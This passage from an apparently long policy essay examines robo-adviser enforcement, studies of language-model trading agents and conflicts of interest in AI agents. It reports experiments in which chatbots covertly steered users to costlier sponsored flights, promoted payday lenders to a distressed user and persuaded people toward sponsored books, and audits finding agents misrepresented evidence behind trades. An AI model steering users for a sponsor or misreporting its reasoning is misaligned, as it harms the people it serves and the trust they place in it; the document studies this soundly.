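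In all four orders, the firms had made false statements or hidden something important, which the SEC could prove by comparing what they told clients with their code, accounts and internal analysis. None of the orders found that a robo-adviser had put a client in an unsuitable portfolio. The cases are therefore good evidence that the SEC can enforce honesty about software, but weak evidence that it can enforce good investment judgment. Unsuitable portfolios may be rare when a program can choose only from a short list of diversified funds.

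### What examiners found in 2021

SEC inspections of firms that gave automated advice suggest that weak controls were common across the industry. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers* says that nearly all the inspected firms received a deficiency letter, which lists problems a firm must fix. SEC examiners reported the findings on 9 November 2021. Deficiency letters are also common after inspections of human advisers, and they do not mean that clients lost money.

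Still, the problems are directly relevant to consumer agents. CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers* reports that many firms had no policy for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended or rebalanced portfolios as promised. These firms had owed a fiduciary duty all along, and SEC staff had recommended such checks more than four years earlier.

Examiners also doubted whether many firms qualified to register with the SEC, according to Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From Its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021). Small advisers normally register with a state, but those that advise clients through a website can register with the SEC under an exception, which the SEC tightened in 2024.

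### Whether clients did better

The study by D'Acunto and colleagues is useful because it separates clients who needed help from those who did not. It followed customers of an Indian broker that introduced a portfolio tool in July 2015. The tool loaded a customer's shares and used three years of daily prices to propose how much of each to hold. The proposal could also include up to 15 other frequently traded shares. By default, the tool sought the highest return for the risk taken. The customer could then place all the trades with one click.

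This tool was more like an AI agent set to ask for approval than a typical US robo-adviser, because the customer had to approve the trades and it bought individual shares instead of funds.

People who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Customers who had held more than ten ended up with slightly fewer and traded more, but their performance did not improve on average. Monthly trading fees rose by about 15% across all users, so the broker earned more even from customers who did not benefit.

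The tool also reduced some common mistakes. Before using it, customers were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell shares that had gained than shares that had lost, a habit known as the disposition effect. That gap shrank by nearly a third after they started using it.

A simple comparison of customers before and after they used the tool could mislead, because someone might turn to it just when they had already decided to trade more. D’Acunto and colleagues therefore used the broker's phone records. On certain days, its human advisers called clients to promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients whom the advisers had tried to reach on the same day but who did not pick up:

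effect of the tool = (change for clients who used it) − (change for clients who missed the call).

Most results held, but the fall in volatility did not. The comparison is also not truly random, because the first group excluded clients who answered but declined the tool. People willing to try it may have been about to change their portfolios anyway. In the published version, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) report that even well-diversified investors had somewhat lower volatility afterwards, though they still traded more.

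American evidence is also favourable. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) studied people who had managed their own investments before joining a large service that combined software with human advisers. The service moved them out of individual shares and expensive funds into cheap index funds, which improved their returns for the risk they took, mainly by lowering the risk. An earlier version of the study found the largest gains among people who had little investment experience, held a lot of cash or traded heavily. One limitation is that Utkus worked at Vanguard, an investment company. Another is that clients could speak to a person, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the software.

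*Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (2019) compared real investors' returns with those of simulated robo-advisers. The median low-income investor would have gained 4.13% by switching to a robo-adviser, against 2.76% for the median high-income investor. These gains depend on investors leaving the simulated portfolio alone.

None of these studies measures the effect of fiduciary duty itself. The Indian tool did not operate under the Investment Advisers Act, and the American service may have helped clients because index funds are cheap and diversified. Researchers would need to compare similar software with and without the duty to isolate its effect.

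### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023, the SEC tried to go further than the existing duties. It voted 3–2 to propose a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive software in their dealings with investors (Powell, 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*). If the software put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* describes this as a shift away from the traditional reliance on disclosure.

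Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, worried that a program might optimise partly for the firm's interests. Investors could not easily see this, and a disclosure would not change what the program did. An unsigned public comment, *Securities Artificial Intelligence Regulation Recommendations*, recommended that regulators hold AI systems to the same standard as human advisers and require outside reviews of systems whose reasoning nobody can see.

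Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that Regulation Best Interest and the rules for advisers already required firms to address conflicts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts*. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, complained that the SEC had not shown with data that a new rule was needed.

Betterment, which had settled its own case six months earlier, argued in its letter that the proposal covered almost any useful software. The definition included any algorithm or "similar method or process" that guides investment behaviour. Betterment charges most clients a percentage of their assets, so it earns more when a portfolio grows, and it feared that the rule would treat even this fee as a conflict. It warned that compliance costs would make small accounts uneconomic.

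The criticism that the rule was too broad is persuasive. A program that rebalances a pension does not create the same danger as one that promotes options because the broker earns more from them. The SEC could have narrowed the rule to software that raises a firm's revenue whether or not the client does well.

In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, had criticised the rule's "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" and welcomed the decision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future rule would need a new proposal.

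As drafted, the rule would probably have covered a broker's in-app agent, but it would not have bound an AI company that was neither a broker nor an adviser. It also would not have prevented the $4,000 loss, because the options trades were not caused by a conflict of interest.

### How much carries over to language models

The SEC's cases depended on fixed software and on registered firms that it could inspect and charge. Consumer agents often lack one or both.

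| | Robo-adviser | Broker's in-app agent | Assistant connected by MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's input | Answers to set questions | Instructions in the client's own words | Instructions in the client's own words |
| Possible investments | A list of funds the firm has chosen | Shares, options and crypto | Shares, options and crypto |
| Result of the same input twice | The same portfolio | Possibly different trades | Possibly different trades |
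| Firm that examiners can question about the choices | A registered adviser | A registered broker, which says it gives no advice | Possibly none |

An examiner could tell from Wealthfront's code that it did not check for every wash sale, but reading a language model's code would not reveal whether the model will buy options for a cautious client. The examiner would have to give the model the same instruction many times and count the bad trades. If the model made such a trade once in 200 attempts, a test of 20 attempts would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and the examiner would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

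That is feasible, and in one respect easier than examining a person, because nobody can put a human adviser through the same client meeting 600 times. Human advisers also vary in their judgment and cannot always explain it, yet they owe a fiduciary duty. Unpredictability therefore justifies changing how examiners test for compliance, but not dropping the duty.

Trust law offers a model for this. A trustee may delegate investment decisions, but must choose the delegate carefully, set limits and monitor the results. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* concludes that trustees could delegate to AI on these terms, although an opaque system would make it harder to prove that they had chosen it prudently. A broker could follow the same steps without being able to predict each trade.

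Updates may be a bigger problem. Betterment's engineers changed its software without anyone correcting its promises to clients. In July 2017 the firm adopted a policy requiring compliance staff to consider whether software changes made its disclosures inaccurate, but the errors persisted for almost two more years. An agent's model may come from another company, which can change it without the broker's compliance staff knowing. The broker would need a contractual right to advance notice, or the ability to keep using the old version until it had tested the new one.

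The lack of a registered firm is harder to fix. SEC examinations led to the Betterment investigation, as the SEC (2023) acknowledged, and contributed to the Schwab case. The SEC can investigate an unregistered company that it suspects of acting as an adviser, but it does not routinely examine such companies.

### What the record means for the five positions

The robo-adviser cases weaken the argument that users should be solely responsible. A Betterment client could hardly have noticed that a program checked for tax losses every other day instead of daily. In 2018 Betterment also changed its contract to disclaim liability for missed tax losses, and the SEC found that making such changes without notice breached Betterment's fiduciary duty. The Indian study is more encouraging about users who approve trades, but the broker chose the formula, and customers did not have to judge a different idea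 each time.

Supporters of existing adviser duties can point out that the robo-adviser industry grew under them. By August 2023, Betterment managed over $40 billion for more than 800,000 clients, typically charging 0.25% of their assets a year or $4 a month. Very small accounts are still hard to serve, because a $4 monthly fee would take almost 4% of the average Robinhood agentic account each year. The 2021 examinations also showed that the duties did not make firms careful from the start.

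Schwab's case supports both sides of the argument over a new duty of loyalty. The SEC recovered a large sum under existing law without having to prove what an algorithm "intended", because the bank's profits and Schwab's own analysis showed the conflict. But the SEC penalized Schwab mainly for concealing the conflict. Banning such conflicts even when firms disclose them would still require a new law or SEC rule.

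The most useful part of a robo-adviser for supporters of risk controls may be its list of permitted funds. A broker could similarly let people who use agents restrict their accounts to diversified funds. This restriction would rule out many of the strategies that Robinhood advertises, so it would work better as a default than as a requirement.

Supporters of refunds can note that Schwab's and Betterment's clients were due money without having to sue, but those clients waited a long time. Betterment's earliest coding error began in November 2015, and the SEC's order came in April 2023. A rule requiring firms to correct a proven software error within weeks would have helped these clients more than a large penalty seven years later.

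A trial could show whether adviser duties improve agents. A broker could offer the same agent to two randomly chosen groups of customers and accept fiduciary responsibility for only one of them. Researchers could compare how often each group's agents broke their mandates, how much they traded and what the customers earned after costs. The SEC would have to approve the arrangement, and the broker could not withhold any duty that the law already imposes.

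Without a trial, researchers could make a rougher comparison between Coinbase's registered adviser and the outside agents that Coinbase also accepts. Cautious customers may prefer the registered service, so researchers would have to compare people with similar savings and aims. They should also record what each service allows its software to buy. If the registered service did better only because it offered fewer risky investments, a broker could get much of the benefit by limiting what agents can buy, without taking on the full set of adviser duties.

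## Whether agents trade well enough to be trusted with a mandate

A robo-adviser chooses from a short list of funds, but an agent with an open-ended mandate does not, so its user depends much more on how well it trades. Strict duties would cost firms little if agents trade soundly, since few customers would have a claim to bring. But if agents lose money through mistakes or needless trading, leaving those losses with users is harder to defend.

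An agent should be judged on whether it follows its instructions and does about as well as a cheap index fund for the risk it takes. This is fairer than requiring it to beat the market, since most professional fund managers fail to do that after fees, and an adviser who puts a client in an index fund has done nothing wrong.

### Recent models in a replayed market

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models in 91 replays of three periods in the US stock market. The newest model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, had training data up to June 2026. Each agent started with a simulated $100,000 and could hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, headlines and its own positions, and replied with a list of orders. The simulator filled these at the next opening price and charged trading costs.

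Between 2 January and 11 November 2026, a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. In runs that hid the companies' names, the six models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%. All six beat the fund in 2022, when it lost 18.6%, but mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash.

Wang therefore estimated how much of each return came from exposure to the market and to broad types of share, such as growth companies. The remainder, called alpha, is the usual measure of skill in picking investments. No run had an alpha that differed significantly from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year.

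The agents' individual decisions were no better. Wang compared each one with the same trade in a random share from the same industry. An agent with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and these averaged the 54th. The shares they sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

Their timing was poor in the 2020 crash. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Financial advisers often have to talk clients out of this mistake.

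Each run made about 100 trades. When two runs of the same model differed only in their random seed, which sets the random parts of a simulation, they finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Two customers who gave the same model the same instructions could therefore end the year with quite different returns.

These were small and mid-sized models, so the results may not hold for stronger ones. None of them were in Robinhood's September demonstration. The agents also saw at most three headlines per company and could not search the web.

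### Accounts with real money

The largest record of agents trading real money comes from DX Research Group, which runs a platform where such agents trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with the cryptocurrency ether. For 21 days in February and March 2026, agents running on the model Qwen3-235B traded 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no business behind them. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half of what it started with.

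Fees explain much of the agents' losses. The platform took 2.3% of every swap, so an agent that swapped its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it to fees alone. The agents averaged almost 90 transactions each, though many probably involved only part of the balance. Owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions made a profit about four times as often as was typical, but they may also have been more careful people.

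The company's second group of agents traded from June to August 2026, mostly in simulated accounts at live prices. They traded perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. In one week in August, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, so it may over-represent successful traders. The agents would have lost $148,000 in total even without fees, so fees were not the main problem for this group.

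The agents handled risk badly. Their median position was five times the money behind it, whether the market was calm or volatile. About 3% of positions ended in liquidation, which happens when losses have used up nearly all the trader's collateral and the exchange closes the position. Those positions accounted for 74% of gross losses.

A more capable model might not trade better. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, even though Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-plus. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent, however. When the researchers required a trade and repeated each situation three times, it changed its choice in 35% of cases, against 90–95% for the two Qwen models. The test covered short-term crypto trades, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would manage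 a long-term portfolio better.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which Nof1, a US AI laboratory, started in October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the aim was to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 of real money and the same instructions. They traded crypto perpetual futures for 17 days and could borrow to take positions of up to 20 times their stake.

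The returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) differ from the closing balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Return, according to Sina | Closing balance, according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
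| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also puts the loss for OpenAI's model at 63%. By either set of figures, the six models together lost 28% to 30% of their money. Qwen made only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238, which added to Gemini's costs. Sina does not report how far each account fell from its highest value, which matters to a user with a limit on losses because an account can fall by half and still end with a profit.

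A second contest, Season 1.5, ran from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index, each under four sets of rules. Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, but all 32 together lost about a third of their $320,000. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.1% across its four accounts. It made 158 trades under the rules that let models see their rivals' results, while Qwen made 1,418 in one run with the same instructions.

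Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that giving a language model full control of money did not yet work. Sina reported in November 2026 that Nof1 had not begun Season 2 of its contest and would not offer trading agents to ordinary users until that season ended. Sina also cited Flat Circle's tally of 11 similar contests, in which the median model made money in only two.

### Live prices without real money

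Tests with simulated accounts avoid real losses and can record more about each decision. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days and found that a high score on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not imply good trading results. Wang points out that nobody can rerun those days to test a newer model.

Even a model's lead over its rivals may not last. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade US shares and crypto from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 19 to 29 times, depending on the set-up. When the agents had trading rules to follow, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7%. GPT-5.4's largest fall from a peak was 5.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 4.3%.

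A longer test, *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 models simulated accounts of 1 million yuan each. The models could trade the stocks of ten companies on Shanghai's STAR Market over 82 trading days from March to June 2026. Returns ranged from −3.59% to 10.84%, while buying and holding all ten stocks returned 1.66%. GPT-5.1 never traded, and the others made about 115 trades each.

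Liu and colleagues also audited the reasoning behind the trades. They found a fault or an unverifiable claim at 73% of the points where agents traded. Most often, the agent had misrepresented its evidence or left out an important fact. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, but 68% of its trading points had such a problem, so its gains can't show that its reasons were sound. When the researchers replayed the accounts without the trades that had poor evidence, the average return was 8.9 percentage points higher, though the result covers only one short period.

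Options are harder still to trade. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents on several kinds of options trading, including contracts that expire the same day, and typical returns were negative in every task. When the agents had no information about their own portfolios, their largest loss from a peak roughly tripled on average. The agent in the $10,000 example may therefore have chosen a product that agents trade particularly badly.

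### Studies in which agents beat the market

The strongest favourable evidence comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). Each night from April 2025, Chen and Pu asked a leading US model to search the web and score about 1,000 large companies from −5 to 5. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring shares, updated daily, would have gained about 50% over nine months, while the index gained 26%.

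The model made its predictions before the results existed, so it could not have read about them. It could also search far more widely than Wang's agents, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. However, Chen and Pu's draft gives the portfolio's alpha as 0.184% a day in the text and 0.334% in the tables.

Trading costs would have reduced the gain but probably not eliminated it. On average, the portfolio replaced 57% of its shares each day. If selling one share and buying another cost 0.1%, trading costs would be 0.057% a day, less than a third of the smaller alpha. But nine months is a short record. The model also only ranked shares, while a fixed rule decided how many to hold, and the portfolio used no options or borrowed money. A user who gives an agent full discretion has none of these safeguards.

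In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, but it also fell further from its peak than the fund did. The language model may not have produced the gain, because the account relied on fixed fallback rules and the researchers tested the model's contribution only in later replays. The system also favoured shares that had been rising, a strategy that worked well in 2026 even without AI. A simple trend-following rule in Wang's test returned 19% that year, more than the average return of any model.

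In *Beyond Prompting*, Huang and Fan (2026) used an agent as a researcher. It invented formulas for predicting the next day's share prices, tested them and kept the best. The resulting portfolio had an exceptionally high Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 2.75. But it traded more than its entire value every day, and trading costs cut its total return over four years from 139% to about 75%. Few ordinary users could copy it, because it involved betting against hundreds of shares.

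Huang and Fan chose the formulas using data up to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to 2024. This kept later prices out of the selection, but the language model may still have learned about those years in training.

### How backtests mislead

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. It works only if the strategy has no information from after the date of each trade. This is hard to guarantee for a language model, because its training data may describe what happened next. For a model trained in 2025, that data probably includes reports that US interest rates rose sharply and technology shares fell in 2022.

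Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and the true ranking was 0.69 for 2022 but 0.25 for periods after its training ended.

However, memory does not always improve trading. When Wang gave the model price data and asked for forecasts, adding the companies' real names did not make the forecasts more accurate. But a reader usually can't tell whether a good result came from memory. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), another benchmark, hid companies' identities to limit this problem. According to Wang, most of its agents' returns also came from market and style exposure.

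Matching news to the wrong time can have the same effect. Suppose a company announces strong profits at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by date would let the agent buy at the 4 p.m. price, before the announcement. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. It gained 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date but lost 0.067% with the correct times.

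The choice of companies can also raise every agent's returns in a backtest. Wang's 56 companies are large today, so most of them must have done well in the past. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40% in 2020, against 17% for the S&P 500 fund.

Finally, a simulation needs an assumed price for each trade. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that many studies assume the whole order goes through at the closing price. Real orders may go through only in part or move the price, which hurts agents that trade often more than those that rarely trade.

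### The cost of frequent trading

Many people also earn less because they trade too much. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 households at a US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, compared with 16.4% for the average household and 17.9% for the market. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned similar returns, so the gap between them came mainly from the cost of trading.

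Commissions have since fallen to zero at many brokers, but traders still pay the spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell. Suppose an agent trades the whole account in and out *n* times a year and each round trip costs a fraction *c*. The share of the money left, before any gain or loss on the investments, is

(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

If an agent buys and sells the whole account once on each of the year's 252 trading days, at a cost of 0.1% per round trip, trading costs alone reduce the account to 0.999²⁵², or about 78%, of its starting value. That 22% loss exceeds the 20% at which regulators begin to suspect excessive trading. The agent's investments would have to gain almost 29% to break even.

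| Whole account traded in and out | Loss at 0.03% a round trip | Loss at 0.1% | Loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.4% | 1.2% | 11.4% |
| Weekly | 1.5% | 5.1% | 40.7% |
| Every trading day | 7.3% | 22.3% | 92.1% |

The lowest cost is realistic for shares in large US companies, for which Chen and Pu report a median spread of about 0.03%. Options and thinly traded shares can easily cost 1% or more, so an agent that buys and sells them every day would need extraordinary skill to make money.

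People also make bad choices when trading is free. Barber, Odean and two colleagues found in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022) that the shares Robinhood customers bought most heavily each day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days. Wang's agents similarly tended to buy shares with the best recent news, but with no measurable benefit or harm. Results are worse for riskier products. In India, SEBI found that 93% of individuals who traded futures and options lost money over the three years to March 2024.

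An agent could therefore trail an index fund and still do better than its user would have done alone. Only brokers have the data to make that comparison, and none appears to have published the returns customers earned using agents. Robinhood's public figures cover customers, tool uses, trading volume and assets, but not gains or losses.

The average customer probably isn't losing much to trading costs. Agentic accounts have traded about six times their current balance, which is roughly three round trips, since buying and selling both count towards volume. If each round trip costs 0.1%, the total is about 0.3% of the balance. The true cost could be two or three times higher because balances were smaller in the early months, and a few customers whose agents trade constantly could be paying much more than the average.

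Robinhood could settle the matter by publishing the full range of returns after costs, including accounts that customers have closed. Comparing each customer's agent with the same person's ordinary account over the same period would be especially useful, as would separate results for agents that ask for approval and those that don't.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

A contest of a few weeks says little about skill, especially when the agents borrow to trade crypto. Suppose six traders have no skill at all and each account has a volatility of 100% a year, a modest figure for this kind of trading. Over 17 days, the standard deviation of their returns is

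100% × √(17/365) ≈ 22%.

Qwen won the first Alpha Arena season with a 22% gain. If the six models' results were independent, the best of them would gain about 27% on average through luck alone. The models' combined loss is harder to attribute to chance, but they all traded in the same market, so it is much weaker evidence than six independent failures would be.

Shares are less volatile, but an agent's advantage is also likely to be smaller. In Wang's runs, the standard error of alpha after one year was about 7.2 percentage points. It falls with the square root of the number of years. By the usual statistical standard, alpha has to be about twice its standard error before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, so the number of years needed is roughly

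(2 × 7.2 / alpha)².

| True advantage over the market | Record needed |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 52 years |
| 5% a year | 8 years |
| 10% a year | 2 years |
| 20% a year | 6 months |

Even with an eight-year record, an agent with an advantage of 5% a year, which would be remarkable for a professional investor, would have only an even chance of passing the test. An 80% chance would require a record about twice as long. Developers now replace their models within months, so no customer will ever see an eight-year record for GPT-6 Luna.

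Running many agents at once reveals less about whether they can pick good shares than their number suggests, because they all experience the same market. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as separate evidence made their results look about two and a half times as precise as they were. A broker with 200,000 customers could still measure within weeks how much its customers' agents spend on trading and how often they break instructions, without waiting to find out whether they can pick good shares.

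### Following the user's instructions

An agent with no special skill at picking stocks could still be useful if it reliably did what the user asked. Wang tested this by telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The proportion of its money held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. Its largest loss from peak shrank by 9.4 points.

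Agents had trouble following more complicated instructions. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents strict limits and softer preferences, told them which took priority, and used a program to check every decision. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.68 for keeping to the strict limits, where 1 would mean it never broke them.

Long-running agents can also follow the wrong instructions. Barton and colleagues found one that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Other agents traded far more often than their settings allowed because the user's written strategy seemed to require it. In the company's earlier system, the settings took priority over the written strategy. A user would need to know which takes priority before relying on either.

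A limit such as "never lose more than 10%" is harder for an agent to follow than a cash target. The S&P 500 fund fell 8.9% from its peak in 2026 and 24.5% in 2022, so even an agent that held only ordinary shares could have broken the limit.

Asking an agent to think about risk may not reduce the risks it takes. Barton and colleagues asked agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated their position. The agents did so for 45% of new positions but took risks of the same size. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions for which agents did the calculation, compared with 1.2% of the rest, probably because agents tended to do it when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

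In a replay of past positions, an automatic exit worked better. Selling after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39% per position, though the agents still lost money overall. But the exit has to be in place from the start, and during one 48-hour period a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective order their agents had tried to attach.

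## Whether agents serve their users or someone else

An agent can spend money badly without being disloyal. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees, and treat this kind of mistake as a separate problem from loyalty. It would become a question of loyalty if the company behind the bot earned a commission on the eggs and had set the bot up to favour them. A duty of loyalty would not address ordinary mistakes, so it is worth imposing only if agents favour someone else over their users, or are likely to.

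An agent could serve someone other than its user because the company running it has a financial reason to steer it. The model could also have a bias that no company chose, or a seller could influence it from outside.

### Who earns money when an agent acts

Robinhood charges no commission on shares, ETFs or options on shares. Instead, according to The Information, trading firms and exchanges pay it for sending them customers' orders, which is called payment for order flow. The trading firms, known as market makers, profit from the spread between buying and selling prices. If a market maker buys a share from one customer at $10.00 and sells it to another at $10.02, it earns two cents and can pay the broker part of that.

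In July it was too early to tell whether agents' orders were worth more or less than other customers' orders. A market maker loses out if it sells a share for $10.02 and the share is worth $10.05 a minute later. Agents that react quickly to news could therefore earn Robinhood smaller payments, while agents with predictable strategies could earn it larger ones. Even with smaller payments, Robinhood could gain if agents increase its customers' overall trading.

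Robinhood can do little to act on this incentive when a customer connects an outside assistant, because another company writes the assistant's system prompt. It has much more control over its in-app agent, which it could tell to look for options trades more often. The evidence so far shows only that Robinhood would benefit from doing so.

Robinhood announced in September that customers can buy data and tools for their agents from 11 companies. The most expensive, Options Trader by Unusual Whales, costs $30 a month after a free trial and is marketed as a way to find the customer's "next options trade". A full year at that price would cost $360, or 29% of the average agentic account. An agent with options data might also trade more options, which would bring Robinhood more payments for orders. The announcement lists the apps' prices but not whether Robinhood keeps a share.

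Because OpenAI's Luna is free to use, customers have a reason to choose it over other developers' models. This helps OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Luna makes worse trades.

Amazon has a more direct conflict of interest because it runs both a shop and a shopping agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Alexa for Shopping draws on a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon could use these data to help the agent find what the user wants, or to learn which advertisers' products the user is likely to accept. The researchers identify the incentive but do not measure any harm to shoppers.

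| Payment or benefit | Who gains | Possible effect on the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for order flow | Broker | More trades, especially in options | Incentive only |
| Data subscriptions | Data companies, and perhaps the broker | More trades of the kind the data covers | Incentive only |
| Free use of one model | That model's developer | Customers choose a model by its price | Incentive only |
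| Referral fees and advertising | Deployer | Preference for sellers that pay | Steering in experiments |

Advertising is the newest of these incentives in AI assistants. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million in annualised revenue (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). An advertisement beside an answer need not change the answer, so the important question is how a model behaves when its deployer asks it to favour a sponsor.

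### Sponsored flights at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models acting as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt named some sponsoring airlines and suggested giving them priority, but did not require it. Each model had to recommend one of two comparable flights, and the sponsored one cost roughly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

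The researchers also varied the airline's commission between 1% and 20% of the fare. This had no consistent effect, so most models seem to have followed the suggestion in the prompt regardless of how much the company would make.

In another test, the user asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and in 89% of those cases it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times in any model's answers. A rule that prohibited only lying would therefore not have covered these answers.

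The models were doing what the deployer asked. The result matters because a real deployer could write the same prompt, and the user would not see it. When the researchers told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly when asked, so a deployer could easily have its agent produce such a table before recommending a flight. But the researchers tested only recommendations,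 and someone whose agent buys without asking would not see the table.

The most worrying result involved a user in financial distress and an assistant whose system prompt told it to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. Both OpenAI models did so in all 100 of their trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that mentioned the lenders or their loans as promotion, even if it warned against them, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this rarely affected the count.

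### Whether a label protects the buyer

These experiments used imaginary customers, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so a person who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books they thought it favoured.

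| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

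The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's influence by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. This supports Genasci Smith and colleagues' argument that a loyalty rule should do more than require disclosure.

The five models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. In the flight test, where the prompt only made a suggestion, Claude had favoured the sponsor much less than most other models. The two tasks were quite different, but a model that resists a suggestion may still follow a direct instruction.

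The book experiment is better evidence of steering than of harm. Sponsored books were no worse on average, because the researchers had chosen them at random. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as other people. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% of them changed their minds. The harm would have been much clearer if the sponsored books had cost twice as much.

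### Biases that no company chose

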